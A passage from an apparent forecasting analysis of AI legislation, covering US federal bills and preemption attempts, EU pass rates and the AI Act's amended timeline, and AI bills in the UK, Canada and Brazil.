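The duty on companies began a year later. Websites and apps that host users' content must run a process for reporting such images, remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty and can seek civil penalties. The act has therefore met all three conditions for enforceable law since at least May 2026, when platforms had to comply. It does not regulate companies that build image generators unless they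 also run a platform it covers.

The Take It Down Act shows how misleading a bill's official record can be. Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the first version in 2024. The Senate passed it without objection that December, and congressional leaders then put its text into a stopgap spending bill. Trump and Elon Musk attacked the spending bill for unrelated reasons, leaders replaced it with a shorter one, and the act died when the Congress ended. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate again passed it without objection, the House approved it 409 to 2, and it became law within about four months.

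Counting by bill number gives one failure and one success. In early 2025, a forecaster who considered only how often federal AI bills pass would have started with an estimate of 2 or 3 percent. That was far too low for a bill that had just passed the Senate unanimously and had the support of First Lady Melania Trump and several large technology companies.

Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that platforms would remove lawful images because 48 hours leaves little time to check a claim. They also pointed out that the act has weak safeguards against false requests. These objections had little effect on the vote, probably because few legislators wanted to appear to defend the images the act targets. A frontier safety bill lacks this advantage because the victims of the harms it addresses are hypothetical or hard to identify, and its costs fall on companies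 that can explain them in detail to Congress.

### Bills that pass inside other bills

Bill counts miss text that passes inside other laws, as they did with New York's budget act. In Congress, members often add such text to "must-pass" bills, which legislators expect to become law whatever else happens. Examples include the annual defense authorization and bills that fund the government. A member whose own bill is stuck can ask the negotiators of a must-pass bill to add its text.

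Political scientists call these proposals "hitchhikers". Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, used text-matching software to look for bills introduced between 1993 and 2014 whose language reappeared in other laws. They found that more Senate bills became law as hitchhikers on House bills than on their own.

A Senate bill was therefore more than twice as likely to become law by either route as to pass alone. If the same were true of AI bills, a Senate bill with a 2.5 percent chance of passing alone would have more than a 5 percent chance overall. The study covers all subjects and ends before most AI bills were written, so doubling the rate is a rough correction. It also measures whether a bill's text survived in a larger law, but negotiators may have left out the parts that mattered most to its sponsor.

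Congress enacted five of the eight laws in the table as parts of larger acts. Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson introduced the National AI Initiative Act in March 2020 as H.R. 6216, which did not pass on its own. Negotiators put a version into the defense authorization for 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto two days before that Congress's term ended. The Advancing American AI Act also began as a separate bill, S. 1353 in the Senate, and became law in the defense authorization for 2023.

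Must-pass bills are a less reliable route for rules that a well-organised industry opposes. The Senate's version of the defense authorization for 2026 included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final text. They kept the limits on investment in China and a provision that sets up a Defense Department committee to study the most advanced AI. One objection from a committee chair or party leader can be enough to remove a provision, because negotiators need the bill to pass and can do without almost any part of it.

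Forecasters should therefore word the question as whether a duty becomes federal law "in any bill". Anyone resolving it has to read the final defense and spending acts, because the original bill's page may still list the bill as introduced after the duty has become law.

### Federal preemption of state AI laws

The most important AI proposal to recur in Congress is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A preemption act could make the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois unenforceable. Recent versions would also create binding federal safety duties for frontier developers.

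| Date | Where the proposal appeared | State rules it would displace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Budget bill | Most AI laws, for ten years | House passed it, Senate removed it |
| November to December 2025 | Defense authorization for 2026 | State AI laws | Left out of the final act |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft | Rules on developing AI models, for three years | Sponsors drew a narrower bill from it |
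| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | New duties on developers in three areas | Referred to committees |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | State AI laws | Under negotiation |
| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Only rules less protective than the federal ones | Summary published, no full text |

The House passed the first version of the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise between Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had just collapsed, and Cruz voted for removal once it was clear that the moratorium would lose.

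Republican leaders tried again in November, looking for a way to put preemption into the defense authorization (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Negotiators published a final text without it in December, and Trump turned to an executive order against state AI laws instead. Preemption failed both times, even though supporters tried to pass it in a bill that was almost certain to become law. A must-pass bill gives much less help to a provision that governors, state legislators and members of both parties are watching for than to one that few people care enough to fight.

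In the next attempt to limit state rules, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before it is introduced as a bill. In exchange for the three-year limit on state rules, it offered federal requirements on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the sponsors' view that AI policy will last only "if it's written by both parties".

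The proposal had sponsors in both parties but also drew opposition from both. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes objections from industry, labour and civil society groups. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a non-starter, and a safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan still hoped for action that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

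The White House meanwhile offered a different exchange, in which it would support laws on children's online safety, digital replicas and age verification if Congress also blocked state AI laws, as Stan reported on 10 June in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026). The House passed a children's online safety package on 29 June, but the Senate had different versions of some of the same measures, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). An exchange like this ties two uncertain bills together, so opponents of either have a chance to stop both.

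Obernolte and Trahan then split off the frontier provisions. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which has three sponsors from each party. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors, set terms for their own purchases and enforce laws that apply to everyone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

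House leaders referred HB9925 to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, pressed for a markup in September and wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). No state frontier law has kept duties of this kind.

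On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that included "floor preemption". State laws that protect people more than the federal act would remain in force, and weaker ones would be preempted. Illinois could presumably keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones, although someone would have to decide what counts as more protective. By 29 November Trahan had not released the full text, and Congress had enacted no preemption statute.

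The change makes the bill more attractive to defenders of state law but may reduce industry support for it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants a single set of national rules and estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on its assumption that state laws slow adoption. Companies that accepted federal audits in exchange for fewer state rules would gain much less from a federal minimum, since any state could still set stricter rules.

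Attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws have so far produced two clear failures and a series of drafts with no final result. Those drafts are too closely related to count as separate trials. The proposals have shrunk from a ten-year suspension of most state AI laws to a federal minimum that states may exceed. Forecasters need to specify which version of "preemption" they mean, because the first would have suspended strict state safety laws, while the latest would leave them in force.

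### What expires on 3 January 2027

The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and its unfinished bills expire then, including those that one chamber has already passed. Sponsors who reintroduce their bills will face a House with a Democratic majority.

| Measure | Last confirmed stage | What happens if Congress does not finish it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Referred to House committees, with a revision announced in November | Sponsors must introduce it again |
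| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026 | Sponsors must introduce it again |
| Children's online safety package | Passed by the House in June 2026 | The House must pass it again |
| Defense authorization for 2027 | Passed by the House and approved by a Senate committee by mid-October | The new Congress must start again |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI far more capable than people, outlaw systems that show warning signs listed in the bill, and pause the development of advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it in September 2026. It had not become law by early December, and a bill this restrictive is very unlikely to pass both chambers in the four weeks left in this Congress. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), Casar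 has already named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress. Dozens of less prominent AI bills face the same deadline, including the five described in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

The defense authorization is the main exception to the poor odds. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, often in December. The House and Senate committee texts were already available in October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared them in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Any AI provision that the negotiators accept can still become law this year, even if it comes from a bill that has never had a hearing. However, the failure in December 2025 is a reason to give preemption a low chance.

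A forecast should also allow for the president signing a bill after the Congress that passed it has ended. President Biden signed the Social Security Fairness Act on 5 January 2025, two days after the 118th Congress ended. The president can also pocket veto a bill that Congress passes in its last days. A question about whether the 119th Congress will enact an AI law should therefore stay open until mid-January.

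## AI legislation in the European Union

Of the EU proposals that reached a final outcome between 2019 and 2024, 91 percent became law, compared with 1.4 percent of measures introduced in the last full US Congress. The EU has enacted three of its four main AI proposals since 2021, including the AI Act, which regulates both particular uses of AI and the most capable general models. But companies that sell AI for hiring or credit decisions don't have to meet the Act's main requirements until December 2027, more than six years after the Commission proposed them.

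### Why most proposals pass

The Commission makes few legislative proposals. It made 468 from July 2019 to July 2024 under the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council jointly adopt laws, according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*. Those proposals covered subjects from fisheries to migration, whereas US state legislators filed more than twice as many bills on AI alone in 2025.

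The Commission also tries to propose only what the Parliament and the Council will accept, so a high pass rate doesn't mean that it gets the laws it would ideally want. Its technical expertise and standing as an honest broker help it judge what they will accept, according to *European Commission's Agenda-setting Influence* in JCMS. It still misjudges some proposals. Boranbay-Akan, König and Osnabrügge (2017), in *The imperfect agenda-setter*, link withdrawals of proposals between 1993 and 2009 to uncertainty about who would hold the deciding votes. Rauh, in *One agenda-setter or many?*, compared 2,237 proposals with the resulting laws and found that some Commission departments anticipate the final text better than others.

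Parliament and the Council usually agree on a law's text before either takes a final vote. Small teams from both negotiate it with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council then approve the result. The 2019–24 term had 973 of these meetings. Members of Parliament challenged 20 of the 187 mandates that committees gave their negotiators for a first reading, and every challenge failed. Parliament and the Council concluded 86 percent of the term's laws at first reading and have not needed a third reading since 2013.

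Parliament and the Council agreed another 118 laws without any trilogue, up from 28 in the previous term. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) attributes the increase partly to urgent measures and partly to codifications, which tidy up existing law. Easy proposals like these raise the pass rate, so a contested AI proposal probably has a somewhat lower than average chance of becoming law.

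Deals between negotiators can still fail. Near the end of the term, national governments in the Council refused to confirm several. They accepted a law on companies' responsibility for their supply chains only after Parliament agreed to cover fewer companies. They also rejected two deals on social security for people who move between countries, one in 2019 and one in 2021, and that proposal was still pending at the 2024 election.

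Elections stop few proposals. The Parliament elected in 2019 continued work on 120 of the 130 unfinished files it inherited under the ordinary procedure.

### The pass rate and how long it takes

Parliament's figures for the last two terms are very similar. The durations come from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024).

| | 2014–19 term | 2019–24 term |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 449 (calendar years 2014 to 2018) | 468 |
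| Laws adopted | 401 | 415 |
| Laws per 100 proposals | 89 | 89 |
| Average time, if agreed at first reading | 18 months | 17 months |
| Average time, if agreed at second reading | 39 months | 39 months |

In the 2019–24 term, Parliament and the Council adopted 415 files and the Commission withdrew 43, so 91 percent of the 458 files that ended became law. This is a more accurate pass rate than the figure of 89, because some of the laws adopted in each term were proposed in the previous one.

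That rate leaves out files that were still open. Adding the 130 inherited files to the 468 new ones gives 598, and 415 is 69 percent of those. The true rate would be that low only if every unfinished file eventually failed, which is unlikely given how many survived the 2019 election. (The number left over in 2024 is uncertain. Parliament reports about 120, subtracting the finished files from 598 gives 140, and Grošek counted about 174.)

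In *Responsive Withdrawal?*, Reh, Bressanelli and Koop (2020) followed 1,288 files between 2006 and 2018. The Commission announced 151 withdrawals and carried out 143 of them, about 11 percent of the files. This is close to the 9 percent of finished files that it withdrew in 2019–24.

A proposal's age was the best predictor of withdrawal in the model. Each extra year on the agenda multiplied the odds of withdrawal (the chance of withdrawal divided by the chance of survival) by about 1.8. The odds were also about five times higher in the first or last year of a Commission's term than in the years between. Proposals that were complex or got more press coverage were less likely to be withdrawn.

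The Commission has recently been withdrawing proposals more often. It planned one withdrawal in its 2023 work programme, six in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 25 in 2026, according to *2026 Commission work programme* (Ioannides, Dalli and Anglmayer, 2025). It plans another 18 for 2027, according to *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* (Bonini, 2026). The Commission says in its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) that these 18 proposals "failed to secure sufficient support" in Parliament and the Council.

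Not all of these withdrawals count against the 91 percent, because the Commission also withdraws proposals made under other procedures. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) lists the 32 proposals it actually withdrew under the 2025 programme, of which only 21 fall under the ordinary procedure. Eighteen of the 32 date from 2018 or earlier, so a new Commission clearing out old proposals accounts for much of the increase.

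Even so, the pass rate may be falling. The Commission has 80 withdrawals planned for 2025 to 2027. If the same share of these are ordinary files that it actually withdraws, it will withdraw about 45 in three years, slightly more than in the whole previous term. If laws keep passing at the earlier pace of 83 a year, the pass rate would be about 85 percent. A forecaster could reasonably start anywhere between 85 and 91 percent for a new proposal with no deadline.

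### Four AI proposals

| Proposal | Proposed | Outcome | Time from proposal to signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | April 2021 | In force August 2024 | 38 months |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | September 2022 | In force December 2024 | 25 months |
| AI Liability Directive | September 2022 | Withdrawn October 2025 | |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | In force July 2026 | Under 8 months |

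Three of these four AI files succeeded, a rate of 75 percent with a Wilson interval of 30 to 95 percent. That interval is too wide to show whether AI proposals do worse than others, so the general rate is the better starting point.

The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, for example by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence about its system. It met resistance from the start. National governments showed little interest, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, and some people questioned whether the EU needed it, since legislators were already extending the Product Liability Directive to software. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, acknowledged the overlap in July 2024 but thought the product rules left enough loopholes to justify a second law. But Parliament's internal market committee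 called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the committee in charge to propose rejecting it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

The Commission announced the withdrawal on 11 February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement", just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) allows that American pressure may have contributed but points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The pattern of earlier withdrawals supports the latter point. The directive was in its third year, and a new Commission was in its first. In Reh and her co-authors' model, that combination multiplies the odds of withdrawal by about 16 compared with a new proposal in the middle of a term, other things being equal. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half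 of 2025, still wanted to work on the directive, but the Commission formally withdrew it that October.

The revised Product Liability Directive addresses some of the same issues. It makes producers liable for damage caused by defective products, including software and AI systems, whether or not they were careless. Each member state must write it into national law. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, about 4.2 years after the Commission proposed them. The answer to a 2022 question about whether the EU would pass "an AI liability law" therefore depends on which directive counts.

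### What changed in the AI Act, and when its duties apply

The AI Act became stricter for frontier developers on its way through Parliament and the Council. The Commission's 2021 text had no separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Legislators added such rules, including duties to assess and reduce severe risks. In the US, frontier bills mostly lost such duties before becoming law. Someone who correctly predicted from the 2021 text that the AI Act would pass could still have failed to predict the rules that matter most for AI safety.

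The Act then scheduled its duties to take effect in stages over three years from August 2024. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the National Law Review calls the Act's first substantive amendment, moved several of the later dates. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists the new dates. The last column of the table shows the time from the Commission's proposal on 21 April 2021 to the first date on which companies must comply and an authority can fine them.

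| Duties | First set to apply | Apply now from | Years from proposal to enforceable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025, with fines from 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | 4.3 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | 5.3 |
| Marking AI-generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | 5.3 |
| Marking AI-generated content, systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 5.6 |
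| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 6.6 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 7.3 |

Stand-alone high-risk systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The second group includes AI in medical devices and machinery. The omnibus also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed it.

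The years in the last column depend heavily on whether "enforceable" means that a rule applies or that a regulator can fine companies for breaking it. The Act's bans began to apply six months before fines were available, and its rules on general-purpose models, which cover frontier developers, began to apply a year before regulators could fine violations.

### The omnibus and the argument over delay

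The Commission proposed the AI omnibus, a bill that amends several laws at once, on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider digital package. The high-risk deadline was then less than nine months away. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the text on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties it postponed would have applied. The omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to signature, compared with an average of 20 months for all laws.

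For months, Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor that tracks AI compliance rules, described the talks as stalling and collapsing. It published a correction after the deal. Its earlier reports may have described individual meetings accurately, but a forecaster who started from the general pass rate would have needed much stronger evidence than a difficult negotiation to predict that the omnibus would fail, especially when both institutions faced a fixed deadline and failure would have left the stricter timetable in place.

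Supporters of delay argued that European standards bodies were late in producing the technical standards companies needed. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as managing risks and keeping records, and leaves much of the detail to these standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Without them, supporters argued, companies would have to guess what regulators wanted, pay for their own legal and technical advice, and perhaps redo the work later. Small companies would find this hardest.

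The other argument was cost. The Commission estimated that the digital package would save €6 billion, though that figure covers changes to data rules as well as AI. Ioannides and her co-authors point out that the Commission published a staff document with the package instead of a full impact assessment. It had done the same with its six earlier omnibus packages. One critic they quote describes omnibus legislation as a "procedural bypass" that gains speed by sacrificing evidence and participation. The European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three urgent proposals, but the digital package was not one of them.

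One argument against delay is that job applicants, students and borrowers will wait another 16 months for safeguards that legislators had already agreed. Another is that companies that prepared on time spent money earlier than their competitors had to, and may be slower to prepare for the next deadline. The lack of standards is a weaker reason for delay than it seems, because following them is voluntary and companies can show in other ways that they meet the requirements.

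Legislators could have dealt with the uncertainty by delaying fines instead of the duties. The Act had already done this for general-purpose models, whose developers had to comply for a year before the Commission could fine them. The same arrangement for high-risk systems would have given companies time to correct honest mistakes while the safeguards applied. The argument for postponing the duties as well is strongest for products such as medical devices, which an outside body may have to approve before they are sold, because that body also needs standards to work from.

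The Commission proposed tying the new dates to the availability of standards, with a final deadline for each group. Legislators rejected the link and made the final deadlines the actual dates, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes as a fixed timeline. Companies therefore got the longest delay the Commission had proposed. Another postponement would require another law, which Parliament and the Council can pass in eight months if a deadline is close, as they did with the omnibus.

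The omnibus delayed only part of the Act, and treating it purely as a weakening would miss two additions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the omnibus gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists new bans alongside the extensions and simplifications.

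### What the EU can enforce against frontier developers today

Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them, give information to businesses that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Act adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Developers of those models must

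- evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the models against theft and attack

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model and require its developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal. Supporters of bills in California and New York failed to obtain such a power, because both states dropped proposed rules against excessively dangerous releases. The maximum fine in the EU is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million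 for a violation of California's SB 53.

The rules for new general-purpose models therefore meet the definition of enforceable law, whether or not the Commission has used its powers. A first fine will usually come much later. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its response, so even an investigation opened in August 2026 would have been unlikely to end in a fine by December. Political pressure to act may be growing, since the Commission's programme for 2027 lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the threats facing the EU.

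### Passage, timing and content in a forecast

Excluding urgent files, the average proposal takes 24 months to reach signature, so an AI safety law proposed by the Commission in January 2027 would be signed in January 2029. If its main duties became enforceable two years after that, as the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models did, companies could face fines from early 2031. If the law took 38 months to pass and four years to phase in, as the AI Act did for AI in regulated products, fines could start in 2034.

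For the EU, timing is a much larger source of uncertainty than passage. Changing the estimated chance of passage from 91 to 85 percent changes the forecast by six percentage points, while moving the deadline from the end of 2030 to the end of 2034 could raise it from near zero to more than 80 percent. Content matters about as much as timing, since the AI Act gained its rules for frontier models after the Commission proposed it, and legislators postponed its high-risk duties after it became law. The two new bans are the main evidence that EU rules can take effect quickly. Legislators put them in a bill that had to pass by August and gave companies only four months to comply.

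## AI bills in other national parliaments

In a parliamentary system, a bill's chances depend mainly on whether the government introduced it. British MPs and peers outside the government introduced about 2,500 bills between 2010 and 2024, and 4.4 percent of them became law. Nearly all bills introduced by British ministers pass. South Korea, Japan, Italy and Vietnam each passed a general AI law between December 2024 and December 2025. Only the South Korean and Vietnamese laws put substantial new duties on AI developers, and neither was fully in force by late 2026.

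### Government bills and private members' bills

The UK has the best data on private members' bills. The table adds up the 2010 to 2024 session totals from the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)*.

| Type of bill | Who can introduce it | Introduced | Became law | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot | 20 MPs drawn by lottery each session | 220 | 83 | 38% |
| Ten minute rule | An MP who wins a slot for a short speech | 806 | 5 | 0.6% |
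| Presentation | Any MP who gives notice | 971 | 17 | 1.8% |
| Lords | A peer | 523 | 5 | 1.0% |
| All | | 2,520 | 110 | 4.4% |

Most of these private members' bills fail for lack of time. Only 698 of them had a date for a second reading, the first debate on a bill's principle, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. On the Fridays reserved for such bills, an opponent can talk until time runs out. Supporters can force a decision only if 100 MPs back them, and that many are rarely in Parliament on a Friday. More than half of the bills that got a second reading and a committee date became law.

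The government also influences which private members' bills succeed. A bill that needs public money can't proceed unless a minister moves a resolution to allow it. Departments sometimes draft small bills and hand them to MPs who have won a place in the ballot. A ballot bill can therefore effectively be a government bill, which helps explain the 38 percent. The government's attitude to a backbencher's AI bill is better evidence of whether it will pass than the type of bill.

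Government bills become law far more often. All 29 that reached the House of Lords in 1996–97 became law, even though the session ended in a general election, according to the House of Lords' *Public Bill Sessional Statistics for Session 1996-97*. These figures exclude any government bills that stalled in the Commons, but few do. No government bill has been defeated at second reading since 1986, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lords PMBs of the 2023-24 Session*.

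The rate appears lower in a more recent session. The Hansard Society (2023) reported that ministers had introduced 56 bills by July 2023, and Parallel Parliament's *Government Bills of the 2022-23 Session* lists 43 that became law before the session ended, or about 77 percent. But by July ministers had already arranged to carry 12 of the unfinished bills into the next session, so most of the remainder could still become law.

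Japan's cabinet submitted 59 new bills to the 2025 ordinary session of the Diet, the national parliament. The Diet passed 58 of them, including the country's AI act, although the governing coalition lacked a majority in the lower house.

Canada also separates government bills from private members' bills and numbers them differently. The Library of Parliament's *Private Members' Public Bills Passed by Parliament* lists the private members' bills that have passed since 1910. It leaves out those that failed, so it doesn't give a passage rate.

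Government bills pass more often partly because ministers, like the European Commission, drop weak ideas before they become bills. The high pass rate therefore applies only to ideas that have become bills. Even an official list of planned bills can mislead. The UK government listed 37 bills alongside the 2026 King's Speech, which set out its programme, but the Institute for Government points out that seven were carried over from the previous session and three were only drafts.

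### Promised or lapsed: the United Kingdom

The British government promised an AI law in the King's Speech of July 2024 but had not introduced one when the parliamentary session ended 21 months later. It had said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. The government set out 40 bills at the time, according to the Institute for Government's *What was in the 2024 King's Speech?*, but none was a general AI bill. Ministers then delayed, partly because of a dispute over whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted work. Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 29th Apr 2026* (2026) records that the session closed on 29 April 2026.

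A forecast for a promised bill needs an extra step:

P(law by the deadline) = P(introduced in time) × P(passes by the deadline | introduced in time)

If a promised bill has a 30 percent chance of being introduced in a session and a 90 percent chance of passing once introduced, its chance of becoming law is 27 percent. Nearly all the uncertainty is about whether it will be introduced. Applying the usual pass rate for introduced government bills to a bill that ministers have only talked about would more than triple the estimate.

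Narrower AI measures did become law in the meantime, as parts of other government bills. Stanford HAI's timeline of the year includes the government's February 2025 announcement that it would criminalise AI tools made to generate sexual images of children. Ministers put the offence in the Crime and Policing Bill, which became an act on the last day of the session, about 15 months after the announcement. As in the US Congress, someone tracking only bills with "artificial intelligence" in the title would have missed the offence.

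In 2025 the House of Lords voted several times, against ministers' wishes, to amend the UK government's Data (Use and Access) Bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Commons, where the government had a large majority, rejected the amendments each time. The final act instead required ministers to publish reports on the subject.

The main private member's bill on AI came from Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would have created an AI authority and required businesses that use AI to appoint a responsible officer. He introduced it in the Lords in November 2023, two weeks after ministers introduced a bill on self-driving vehicles there. The ministers' bill became law on 20 May 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Bills of the 2023-24 Session*. Holmes's bill finished its Lords stages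 that month but had no time in the Commons before Parliament dissolved.

The two bills dealt with different subjects, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sponsorship. The larger sample supports the same conclusion. Five of 523 Lords bills succeeded, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.4 to 2.2 percent for the true rate. Holmes introduced his bill again in March 2025, but it lapsed when the session ended in April 2026 because only ministers' bills can carry over. The same limit applied to another Lords private member's bill listed by Westminster Brief, on algorithmic decisions by public authorities.

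A lapsed private member's bill can still influence the law. In 2018 one MP, Christopher Chope, blocked a bill against "upskirting" (secretly photographing people under their clothes) by objecting to it when debating time had run out. The government then introduced its own legislation. An estimate of whether Parliament will adopt a rule, rather than whether Holmes's bill will pass, should therefore include the chance that ministers take up the idea.

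### Died with the session: Canada

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed even though the government sponsored it. Ministers introduced it in June 2022 as one of three parts of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the law on companies' use of personal data. The act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm. The maximum fine for the most serious offences was C$25 million or 5 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. On paper, the act was stronger than any AI law passed by the other countries discussed here.

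Canada's House of Commons approved the bill in principle in April 2023 and sent it to a committee. Critics objected that the text left ministers to decide later, by regulation, which systems counted as high-impact, and that the government had consulted too little before drafting it. In late 2023 the government proposed long amendments that named categories of high-impact systems and added rules for general-purpose AI. The committee began reviewing the bill clause by clause in 2024 but had not finished when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025.

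C-27 was less likely to pass than a typical government bill. The Liberals had only a minority of seats, and from late September 2024 a dispute over government documents took up most of the House's time. The bill covered both AI and privacy, so an argument about either part delayed both. It was two and a half years old when it died. A forecaster who put its chance of passing near 90 percent in June 2022 should have lowered that estimate well before the final month.

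Canada's prorogation rules are also the reverse of Britain's. Private members' bills from the Commons automatically resume at the stage they had reached, while government bills die unless the House agrees to revive them. In this case neither kind survived for long, because an election followed in April 2025. Evan Solomon, the AI minister in the new government, said that year that the government would not reintroduce C-27 wholesale. Forecasters should therefore treat any later Canadian AI bill as a new case, with its own text and timetable.

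### Passed one chamber: Brazil

Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had not approved it almost two years later. Bill 2338/2023 sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people and their rights, and sets rules for each level of risk. The Senate's version would allow fines of up to 50 million reais, or 2 percent of a company's revenue in Brazil. It would also make AI developers pay the owners of copyrighted works (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*).

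Brazil's AI bill appeared to have strong support when it left the Senate. Senators had proposed almost 200 amendments, but the parties reached an agreement, the committee approved the text without a roll call, and the full Senate then passed it under an urgent procedure, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). The bill's sponsor, Rodrigo Pacheco, was the Senate's president at the time.

Progress in the Chamber was much slower than planned.

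| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | Senate passes the bill |
| 17 March 2025 | Senate sends it to the Chamber |
| May to September 2025 | A special committee holds 12 public hearings |
| November and December 2025 | Committee's planned dates for debate and decision |
| 9 June 2026 | Chamber president Hugo Motta postpones the vote |
| July 2026 | Vote slips until after the October elections |
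| 5 November 2026 | Bill still before the Chamber |

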